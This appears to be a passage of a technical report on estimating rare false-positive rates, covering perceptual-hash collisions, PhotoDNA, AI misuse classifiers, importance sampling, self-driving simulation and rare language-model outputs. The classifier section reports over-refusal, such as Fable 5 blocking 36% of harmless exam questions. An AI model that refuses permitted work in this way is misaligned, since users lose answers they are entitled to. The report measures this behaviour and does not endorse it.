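| Photos in a group | Unlucky groups needed | Chance of 30 or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 × 10^−63 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 × 10^−22 |
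| 5 | 6 | 9 × 10^−14 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 × 10^−11 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 × 10^−7 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 in 300 |

The per-photo rate is the same in every row, so a test on 100 million unrelated photographs could not distinguish these cases. Apple's limit holds for groups of up to five photos and fails for groups of six. Real bursts are probably less dangerous than those in the model, because NeuralHash often gives slightly different pictures different hashes. A burst of ten might produce only three or four matches. But a parent may have hundreds of bursts of the same child, and these bursts also resemble each other.

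Rates can also differ between accounts. Suppose that 1% of accounts hold photos that falsely match at a rate of 1 in 10,000, while the rest never produce a false match. The average rate is still 1 in a million per photo. If each account has 100,000 photos, the average risk per account is 2.5 in a billion, or 2,500 times Apple's limit, and all of it falls on that 1%.

The developer of the hypothetical chat service might copy Apple's idea and report a user only after several messages had passed the threshold. This would protect someone who sends one odd message. It would protect a novelist much less, because chapters that share the same characters, weapons and plot could all be flagged. To measure that risk, the developer would need to test whole accounts, because a random sample of messages would separate related messages from each other.

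### Collisions between faces

Outsiders could examine NeuralHash because Apple had already installed it on its devices. Brad Dwyer, a founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, hashed the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public research collection. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two *collisions*, or pairs of different pictures with the same hash. One pair was a nail and a ski, and the other was a hatchet and a worm, all on plain backgrounds. Dwyer's total of about 2 trillion pairs counts each pair twice. There are about 1 trillion distinct pairs, so the collision rate is about 2 in a trillion per pair.

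Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) found a much higher rate for faces in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and applied it to 202,599 pictures without people and 202,599 portraits of celebrities. They also blurred the portraits to different degrees, because abusers often hide faces. The pictures without people produced no collisions. The unblurred portraits produced 12, the first after about 70,000 pictures. Heavy blurring raised the number to 270, and the first came after about 3,000 pictures.

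If each bit of a 96-bit hash were 1 half the time and independent of the others, the first collision would be expected after about 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion. For portraits, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. This bias alone would lower the expected number only to 2^43.5, about 12 trillion. The rest of the drop, from 12 trillion to 70,000, comes from dependence between the bits. Independent bits should agree about half the time, but among portraits 14% of the pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate bits would therefore have underestimated the chance that two portraits collide by a factor of about 50 quadrillion.

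Hash bits also show some dependence in ordinary photographs. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared the NeuralHashes of about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photos. On average, half of the bits differed, as expected, but the standard deviation was 5.8 bits, compared with 4.9 for independent bits. Very similar hashes were therefore more common than independence would predict.

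Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel project that 0.06% of unblurred portraits would collide in a set of a million, and 5.5% in a set of 100 million. These percentages are the share of pictures that collide with any other picture in the same set, which grows with the set because each picture has more others to collide with. They are not comparable to Apple's much lower figure of 3 in 100 million, because Apple's system would compare each photo with a fixed database, which would not grow as users were added.

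The two kinds of result can be compared if both are expressed as a chance per pair. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate that for portraits NeuralHash is equivalent to an ideal hash of 30.7 bits, so two different portraits collide with probability 2^−30.7, or about 1 in 1.7 billion. Multiplying this probability by the number of database entries gives the chance per photo. Apple did not disclose that number, but Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles a similar database, had made 1,004,611 hashes by the end of 2021, according to its *What is a hash?*. The table assumes a database of 1 million entries.

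| Pictures tested | False matches or collisions | Chance per pair | Chance per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 100 million photos | 3 | 1 in 33 trillion | 1 in 33 million |
| ImageNet | 2 | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| Pictures without people | 0 | below 1 in 7 billion | below 1 in 7,000 |
| Portraits | 12 | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1 in 1,700 |
| Portraits, heavily blurred | 270 | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 67 |

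The third row is an upper bound and the others are best estimates. Finding no collisions among 202,599 pictures only supports an upper bound about 150 times higher than Apple's assumed rate.

If every photo in a library of 100,000 and every database entry were a portrait like these, the expected number of false matches would be 57, and the account would almost certainly pass the threshold of 30. Real libraries and databases are mixed. If three in ten photos and three in ten database entries were such portraits, and no other pairs matched, the expected number would be about 5. That is just low enough to keep the risk of passing the threshold below 1 in a trillion, provided that the matches are independent. Independence is least likely when the matching photos all show the same family.

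Apple's own test, however, found only three false matches in 100 million photographs. With the same three-in-ten mixture, it should have found about 5,000. Perhaps the photographs included few close portraits, or the faces in abuse images are less uniform than celebrity portraits, or the database was much smaller than a million. Apple could settle the question by publishing the size of the database and separate results for photographs of people.

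Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that celebrity portraits are a narrow sample, since most are frontal and more than 70% show white people. They asked organisations that hold real abuse images to run an independent test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical hashes as matches, and they expect that accepting near matches would produce more false positives. Apple reproduced all of their results.

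They also accept that a threshold and human review can greatly reduce the number of mistakes, but they conclude that large-scale use would probably flag many innocent people. They tested single pictures and did not estimate how many accounts would reach 30 matches, so their data do not establish this conclusion. They showed that the false-positive rate depends heavily on the subject of the picture, which cannot be seen from an average over 100 million unspecified photographs.

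Apple's second hash would remove more of the mistakes, but how many depends on whether it errs on the same pictures as NeuralHash. Apple called the second hash independent but gave no figure for how often both err together. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, the computer scientist David Forsyth (2021) judged it highly unlikely that harmless users would suffer. He based this judgement on experiments that Apple had shown him, but the assessment contains no data that readers could use to check it.

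### PhotoDNA and "1 in 50 billion"

Apple's system never went into operation, but Microsoft's PhotoDNA has been in use for more than a decade, and over 150 organisations rely on it. It gives each picture a 1,152-bit hash and treats two pictures as a match when the distance between their hashes is below a threshold. A 2023 European Commission report gives its false-positive rate as at most 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace the figure to 2019 testimony by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and find no explanation there of how it was measured. They also show that the figure was a design goal before PhotoDNA existed, quoting a 2008 list of requirements in which Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid said the technology should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion.

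The rule of three requires 150 billion harmless images without a false match to support this bound. The 2008 requirements also included a speed of 500 images a second. At that speed, one computer would need nine and a half years to test them all, and a hundred computers would need about five weeks. Finding that many images known to be harmless would be harder than testing them.

Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked code on the unblurred portraits, using two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended. At a distance of 150 they found one false match, after about 130,000 pictures, and at 175 they found 32, the first after about 25,000. The code missed 24% of the duplicate or near-duplicate pictures at 150 and 18% at 175, although the 2008 requirements also called for recognising at least 99% of them.

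Whether these results contradict the official figure of 1 in 50 billion depends on whether that figure is per pair or per image. One false match at a distance of 150 is a rate of about 1 in 20 billion per pair. This is compatible with a true rate of 1 in 50 billion per pair, at which a set of this size would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false match. But the requirement concerns the rate per image. Against a database of a million similar portraits, 1 in 20 billion per pair becomes 1 in 20,000 per image, which is 2.5 million times the official figure. At a distance of 175, the rate is 1 in 600 per image, and the results contradict the official figure even if it is per pair.

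As evidence from real use, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's reported false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, which they consider consistent with their own estimates. But people can appeal only after Meta has acted against them, so this figure is presumably the share of triggers that were false, not a false-positive rate.

### Published rates for AI misuse classifiers

AI companies run similar triggers on conversations. Anthropic's classifiers block the answer when they detect a request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A mistaken block deprives a user of one answer, so the company can tolerate a far higher false-positive rate than it could if the classifiers triggered police reports.

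*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of its classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which gives an upper bound of 0.56% on the false-positive rate. Even if they had refused none of the 5,000, the bound would have been 0.06%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later version in *shadow operation*, which means running the trigger on live inputs with the action disabled. Over a month from December 1, 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, which is almost eight times higher but is a share of conversations, each of which may contain several queries. When they rebuilt the old system and ran it on live traffic, it refused 0.073%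 of queries. On that comparison, the new version reduced refusals by about a third. Two intermediate versions refused fewer queries than either the old or the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

The refusal rates also depended on the collection of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the rebuilt system and of one intermediate version so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same thresholds produced refusal rates of 0.073% and 0.038%. A developer who had only WildChat would have overestimated both rates, by different factors. In other cases the estimate could be too low, which is the more dangerous error.

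Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, passes flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. According to Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, the rate of these fallbacks was below 5% at launch. Anthropic says it set the classifiers to block some harmless requests so that they would catch more of the dangerous ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announces an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Calculating the rate after the update would also require the rate before it.

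According to seconds0.pages.dev, an anonymous tester put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The classifier blocked every question on high-school biology, 73% of those on virology and none on mathematics or philosophy, so the 36% mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects.

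| System and inputs | Inputs tested | Share flagged or refused | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early classifiers, Claude.ai conversations | 5,000 | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| Early classifiers rebuilt, live queries | not published | 0.073% | – |
| Later classifiers, live queries | not published | 0.05% | – |
| Fable 5, harmless exam questions | 120 | 36% | 44% |
| Opus 4.8, harmless exam questions | 120 | 0% | 2.5% |

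Anthropic did not publish the number of live queries, so the table gives no upper bound for them. With a month of traffic, the statistical error is probably small. The greater uncertainty is how many flags were mistakes, because the first three rows count both correct and false flags. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about the rate shown. If all the flags were false, a rate of 0.05% (1 in 2,000) would mean the invented service wrongly reported 500,000 messages a day.

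Checking a random sample of the flags would narrow this range considerably. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 1,000 flags come from about 2 million queries. If reviewers found all 1,000 correct, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be about 1.5 in a million. If half were mistaken, the rate would be about 1 in 4,000. To support a bound of 1 in a billion, reviewers would have to check 1.5 million flags without finding a mistake.

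## Rare-event simulation and importance sampling

A developer who tests on collected inputs has to wait for a dangerous one to turn up. With a simulator, the developer can generate dangerous inputs more often than they normally occur, then correct the count for the difference. Physicists first used this idea in 1950 to estimate how often nuclear particles get through a shield.

Suppose the developers of an air-defence missile want to know how often its firing software would fire on an airliner. Their simulator generates airliner flights with random routes, speeds and radio faults, and runs the software on each. Let p be the probability that the software fires on a simulated flight. If the simulated flights match the operating distribution, p is the false-positive rate per flight.

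In plain simulation, the developers run N flights and take the share that meet the trigger as their estimate. That share has variance p(1 − p)/N, so its standard error, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(p × N)).

Estimating a false-positive rate p by direct simulation with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, enough to produce about 100 false positives on average. For a rate of 1 in a billion, that is 100 billion runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion runs, if none of them produces a false positive.

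### Weighted draws

*Importance sampling* replaces the operating distribution with a *proposal distribution*, in which the rare event is common. Let g(x) be the probability density of input x in the operating distribution and q(x) its density in the proposal. Each draw gets the weight w(x) = g(x)/q(x), so a flight that the proposal makes a thousand times too common counts as a thousandth of a flight. With I(x) equal to 1 if x meets the trigger and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N draws is

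(1/N) × Σ (from i = 1 to N) I(x_i) × w(x_i).

Its average over all possible samples is ∫ I(x) × [g(x)/q(x)] × q(x) dx. The two q(x) terms cancel and leave ∫ I(x) × g(x) dx, which is p. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that gives some density to every input that can both occur and meet the trigger. What the proposal changes is the variance:

(1/N) × [∫ I(x) × g(x)²/q(x) dx − p²].

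The best possible proposal is q*(x) = I(x) × g(x)/p, the operating distribution restricted to inputs that meet the trigger. Every draw then has a weight of exactly p, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives the right answer. But computing q* requires p, the number the developers are trying to estimate. It also requires knowing in advance which inputs meet the trigger, which is impossible for a black box, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out. Practical methods therefore try to approximate q*.

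The *effective sample size* of a weighted sample is the number of plain draws that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira (2018) describes it as the number of weighted draws, N, times the ratio of the plain estimator's variance to the weighted estimator's variance. Since the true variances are unknown, software usually approximates it from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw². When applied only to the draws that met the trigger, this formula gives the number of equally weighted hits they are equivalent to.

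### A worked example

Suppose the input is a single number X drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the trigger fires when X exceeds 5. The exact probability of firing is 2.87 in 10 million, so plain sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

Now draw from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 5. Dividing one density by the other gives the weight w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x). About half the draws exceed 5. A draw of 4.2 adds nothing to the sum, a draw of 5.1 adds 2.3 in a million, and a draw of 6 adds 2.5 in 100 million. The integral in the variance formula works out as

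e^25 × P(X > 10) = 5.49 × 10^−13,

or 6.68 × p². Subtracting p² leaves a relative variance of 5.68 per draw, and dividing by 0.01 gives 568 draws for a 10% error. That is about 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs. The 284 or so hits among them have uneven weights and are worth about 85 equal ones.

Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In this example, narrowing the proposal to a standard deviation of 0.7 is enough to make the variance infinite, because draws far above 5 become so scarce, and their weights so large, that the integral for the variance no longer converges.

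### A failure region that the sampler misses

Infinite variance tends to show up as erratic estimates. It is worse for the proposal to miss part of the trigger region, because the estimates can then look stable. If the trigger also fires when X is below −4.5, the true probability rises to 3.68 in a million, and 92% of it comes from the new region. The proposal is centred 9.5 standard deviations above −4.5 and draws a value that low about once in 10^21 attempts, so the developers' 570 draws will look the same as before.

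| | Trigger fires above 5 | Trigger also fires below −4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 2.87 in 10 million | 3.68 in a million |
| Typical estimate from 570 draws centred on 5 | 2.87 in 10 million | 2.87 in 10 million |
| Relative error that the sample indicates | 10% | 10% |
| Draws centred on 5 needed for a 10% error | 570 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Plain draws needed for a 10% error | 350 million | 27 million |

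The estimate is about 13 times too low, and neither the standard error nor the effective sample size reveals the error, because both are computed from the same draws. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because about one sample in 2 × 10^18 would include a draw from the lower region. That draw would have a weight above 10^15, and the estimated "probability" would be in the trillions.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this happens in general when there are two such regions and the proposal is centred on one of them. As the event becomes rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of only the region the proposal covers, while the observed error stays misleadingly small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for language models and calls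 it under-coverage.

Someone who knows about both regions can cover them by taking half the draws from a normal centred on 5 and half from one centred on −4.5, which gives a 10% error with about 940 draws. Without that knowledge, one can still check the estimate with plain simulation. Three million plain draws would produce 11 hits on average, whereas the faulty estimate implies fewer than one. This check is practical for probabilities of a few in a million, but at 1 in a billion it takes billions of runs, which importance sampling was supposed to avoid.

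A formal upper bound requires the same knowledge. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) recommends inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which hold for any finite sample, including a weighted one. If W is the largest possible weight of an input that meets the trigger and N is the number of draws, Hoeffding's 95% upper bound is the estimate plus W × √(ln 20/(2N)). When the trigger fires only above 5, W is 3.7 in a million, and 570 draws give an upper bound of about 4.8 in 10 million. But if the developers cannot exclude failures at negative values, W has no limit, so the inequality gives no finite upper bound.

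Arief and colleagues avoid this difficulty by estimating the probability of a larger region that is guaranteed to contain every failure. They train a neural network to draw the region's boundary. The guarantee holds if any input more extreme than a failure is also a failure, because then any input milder than a safe simulated one is also safe. Some driving situations fit this assumption, since a car that cuts in closer and brakes harder is more dangerous. The assumption fails for text, where a chapter with more violence may score lower than one in which a character calmly plans a murder.

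### Splitting

*Splitting*, also known as subset simulation, does not need a proposal distribution. It needs a score that rises as an input comes closer to meeting the trigger, and it multiplies a series of moderate probabilities:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(trigger | last level before it).

For the airliners, the developers might start with 1,000 flights simulated from the operating distribution and set level 1 at the score that the top 100 exceed, so the probability of reaching it is 0.1. They then copy those 100 flights and make small random changes to each copy. They reject any change that takes a flight back below level 1, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the relative frequencies of flights the same as in the operating distribution. This gives them 1,000 flights typical of traffic above level 1. They set level 2 at the score that the top 100 of these exceed,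 and repeat. If the ninth level coincides with the trigger, the estimate is 0.1^9, or 1 in a billion.

With N independent runs at each level, each factor has a relative variance of 9/N, and the product of all nine has about 81/N. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 8,100 runs per level, or about 73,000 in total, compared with 100 billion for plain simulation. The real error is larger because copies of the same flight resemble each other. Arief and colleagues note that precision depends on how quickly the random changes make the copies differ, and they know of no proof of efficiency that accounts for this.

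*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) compares variants of the method and stresses that its efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are. The choice of score matters even more. In the example with two failure regions, a developer who used X itself as the score would push every surviving draw upwards and again estimate 2.87 in 10 million. The score has to rise on the way to every failure region. If a particular fault code makes the software fire at once, no flight comes gradually closer to firing, so the levels don't help.

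### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal automatically. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as adaptive importance sampling that measures the distance between two distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence. The developer picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different centres, and the method searches it for the member closest to the ideal proposal q*. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the closest member's centre is the average of the inputs that meet the trigger, weighted by w.

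At the start there are no such inputs to average, so the method moves towards them in rounds. For a trigger that fires above 5, the first round draws from the original distribution, centred on 0. The top tenth of the draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.76, which becomes the next centre. The second round draws around 1.76, and the weighted average of its top tenth is 3.32. The third round gives 4.80. More than a tenth of the draws around 4.80 exceed 5, so the fourth round averages all of those and gives 5.19. The developer does not have to specify where to search, and sampling around 5.19 is as efficient as sampling around 5.

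However, a single normal distribution cannot cover two distant regions, so the method may converge on one and miss the other. Arief and colleagues warn that this can cause underestimates that go undetected.

*Improved cross-entropy method for estimation* (Chan and Kroese, 2011) reports that the weights can also become so uneven when inputs are described by many numbers that the estimate is unreliable. If a proposal shifts each of 400 independent standard normal inputs by only 0.2, the average squared weight is e^16, or about 9 million, so 9 million weighted draws are worth about one unweighted draw. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that existing methods do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions, and instead lets the proposal depend on the current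 situation.

### Simulated traffic

Arief and colleagues note that rare-event simulation is widely used in finance, insurance and reliability engineering. Researchers also use it to estimate crash rates for self-driving cars, and the same method can estimate false-positive rates.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers in public highway recordings, and treated 404 of the network weights as random inputs, along with the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. The rare event was a time to collision below a threshold. The table gives their estimates of how often this happened with one driving program, per million runs, with standard errors.

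| Threshold | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 plain runs | 100,000 cross-entropy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. Precision improved for the two rarest events but not for the most common one. The last column also leaves out the 500,000 runs they used to find the proposal. If they had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error in the top row would have been about 4.5 instead of 8.9. The search would be worthwhile only for rarer events, or if the developers reused the proposal many times.

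Three of the four cross-entropy estimates are also lower than those from 1.3 million plain runs, and the one at the 0.19 threshold is lower by about two and a half standard errors. For a second driving program, which used a camera, all four were lower than the plain estimates. Missing part of a failure region would have this effect. Chance could too, because the estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs and so are not independent tests.

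Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved a much larger gain in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their simulator, the surrounding cars behave like drivers in recorded traffic, except that at critical moments a neural network sometimes makes one of them do something dangerous. On 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from 1.58 in 10 million to 3.2 in a thousand, a factor of 20,000. Estimating the original rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, or 2,100 times fewer. This saving is about a tenth of the increase in the crash rate because the weights were uneven. The 91,000 drives contained about 290 crashes, which gave as much precision as 30 equally weighted ones.

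They also ran 234 million plain drives, and the two methods agreed within the precision of the test. The plain drives would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could not have revealed an error much smaller than a third. Unlike the standard error, however, the comparison tested the sampler against something other than its own output. In another experiment, they trained the network differently, which produced more and more crashes, yet the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Producing more failures in a simulation therefore does not prove that the proposal covers the right ones.

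Feng and colleagues tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They report that 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other took the place of more than 20 million drives on each. No one can check this directly, because that would mean driving a real car round a track 20 million times.

The newest study compares its simulated traffic with real crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which human drivers sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle. *Part II* (2026) reports that these drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. Liu and colleagues had adjusted the probabilities of the drivers' errors until the crashes matched real statistics, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

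They then ran the open-source driving software Autoware in this traffic for about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, plain simulation would need only about 33,000 miles for a 10% error. It would need 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver, and because Autoware crashes so often, this test doesn't show how well the method works at the human rate. The tests also revealed faults the team had not known about. Autoware could get stuck at a roundabout when another car encroached slightly, which its developers fixed. It also stopped unnecessarily while turning left on a green light, because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. This unnecessary stop is close to a false positive, and the same simulator could estimate how often it happens.

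Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all other vehicles instead of having it use its sensors. The same simplification in a weapon simulation would leave out much of the danger, since a false positive may begin with a radar misidentifying an airliner.

Aviation engineers have used a similar method for longer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) used radar records to estimate a probability distribution over close encounters between aircraft, from which engineers draw random encounters to test collision-avoidance systems. Starting with an encounter avoids simulating the many hours in which nothing happens, but it gives a risk per encounter, which engineers must multiply by the number of encounters per flight hour to get a risk per flight hour. The results also depend on the simulation's assumptions about pilots. Whether pilots respond to an alert can affect the risk much more than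 which of two generations of the warning system they use.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three tasks for such simulations: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how probable failure is. Only the third gives a false-positive rate. A search for any failure can follow whatever leads to one fastest, without tracking how likely its inputs are in reality.

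This freedom makes searches effective. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where plain simulation had found none. A developer can study and repair such failures, but the number found indicates little about how often failures occur, because a search may return many versions of one problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were really different. The others varied in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

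A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on the false-positive rate either. The rule of three works because the test inputs come from the operating distribution, and the inputs in a search do not. Searching is still worth doing before any estimate, because each failure found shows developers a region that the proposal distribution must cover.

### What the simulation has to know

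Importance sampling multiplies every hit by g(x), so it needs the probability of each dangerous input in operation. A small error in g can matter more than the sampling error, and more draws won't reduce it. If the normal variable in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, its chance of exceeding 5 is 2.7 in a million, almost ten times the calculated figure.

O'Kelly and colleagues state that the probability is meaningful only insofar as someone can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. They add that the search for dangerous situations remains useful even when that distribution is inaccurate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic are biased in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each situation occurs. Recordings of ordinary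 driving do little to correct these biases because they contain so few crashes.

Air-defence developers could take the routes and speeds of airliners from radar records. They would have much less data on the combinations that matter, such as an airliner with a faulty transponder turning towards a warship during a battle. If they assume that such a combination occurs once in 10 million flights but it actually occurs once in 100,000, their estimate of its contribution to the false-positive rate will be a hundred times too low.

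For the invented chat service, the simulator would have to generate benign messages in the same proportions as people write them, including the crime fiction that causes nearly all the false positives. The company can measure the share of fiction in its traffic by reading a few hundred thousand messages, but it can't do the same for kinds of message it hasn't thought of.

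## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model can take the place of a classifier with a threshold. Suppose the invented chat service has a model read each message, reason about it in writing and finish with "report" or "ignore". The model picks its words partly at random, so it may ignore a message on one occasion and report the same message on another. The false-positive rate then averages over two sources of chance: which benign message arrives, and which output the model samples for it. If g(x) is the share of benign messages that are x, and π(x) is the probability that the model reports x, then

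f = Σ g(x) × π(x),

where the sum runs over all benign messages.

Very different models can have the same f. One model might always report the same one in a million messages and never report any others. Another might report each message with a probability of one in a million. If the company runs the model twice on each message and acts only when both runs produce a report, the rate stays at one in a million for the first model but falls to one in a trillion for the second.

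Researchers have mostly studied the two sources separately. To study inputs, they set the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. The model then always picks its highest-scoring word, so π(x) is either 0 or 1. To study outputs, they fix the input and sample many answers.

### Searching for rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task that later work on inputs has followed. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for how likely that token is to come next. Wu and Hilton choose a target token and estimate how often it gets the highest logit on random inputs. If the target were "report" and the inputs were benign messages, this frequency would be the false-positive rate.

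Their inputs were much simpler than messages. They used eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbled Spanish words, and drew each token independently. The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers. To get reference values, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method roughly 2^16 (65,536) model runs per estimate. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce less than one hit on average even for the most common targets. For the rarest, only about one in 15,000 sets of 65,536 runs would produce a hit.

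Two of their methods use importance sampling. The simpler one, which they call Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, changes the probability of each token at each position i in the input:

q_i(x) ∝ g_i(x) × e^(s_i(x)/T).

Here g_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, s_i(x) estimates how much placing x there raises the target's logit, and T sets the strength of the change. The method computes these estimates from gradients, which it recalculates over 256 rounds. Because it treats every position separately, it can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, it would struggle with a model that produces the target only when the last two input tokens are the same.

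Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations because it scores the input as a whole. Its proposal distribution weights each input's original probability by e^(M/T), where M is the target's logit for that input. The method can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it suggests replacing one token, using a gradient to favour promising replacements. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the proportions set by the proposal distribution. It discards the first third of the walk, which still depends on the starting point.

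### Estimating without finding an example

Both methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton argue that finding one should not always be necessary. For example, SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that gives a particular string is practically impossible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

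Their Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies this idea to a language model's last *activation*, a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its logits. QLD records the activations for 65,536 random inputs and transforms them so that their components vary equally and are uncorrelated. It then finds the direction in which the smallest change would give the target the highest logit, and splits each activation into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*. Finally, it combines every *a* with every *b* and calculates the share of these 4.3 billion combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

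Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusually large, and that each is large enough for one input in 30,000. The recorded activations will contain about two large values of each, but probably no input where both are large. Multiplying the two frequencies still gives an estimate of about 1 in 900 million. The estimate is correct only if a and b are independent. Rescaling makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If large values of a and b tend to occur together, the true probability is higher than the estimate.

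The fourth method fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail. The table shows the factor by which each method typically missed the reference value, calculated from the squared logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 13 | 14 | 14 |
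| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method. The version that treats positions separately did best on the one-layer model and the random-walk version did best on the four-layer model, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. But even the best estimates for the four-layer model were typically wrong by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 14 for giving the same answer for every target. Giving QLD more samples improved it only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

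These errors would be larger in practice. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities, partly because their measures of error are undefined for an estimate of zero. A developer would not have reference probabilities with which to fit such a curve.

### When the estimate is zero

The ranking changes without that adjustment. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions using unadjusted estimates. Both importance-sampling methods came last, and they often found no example of the rarest targets and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

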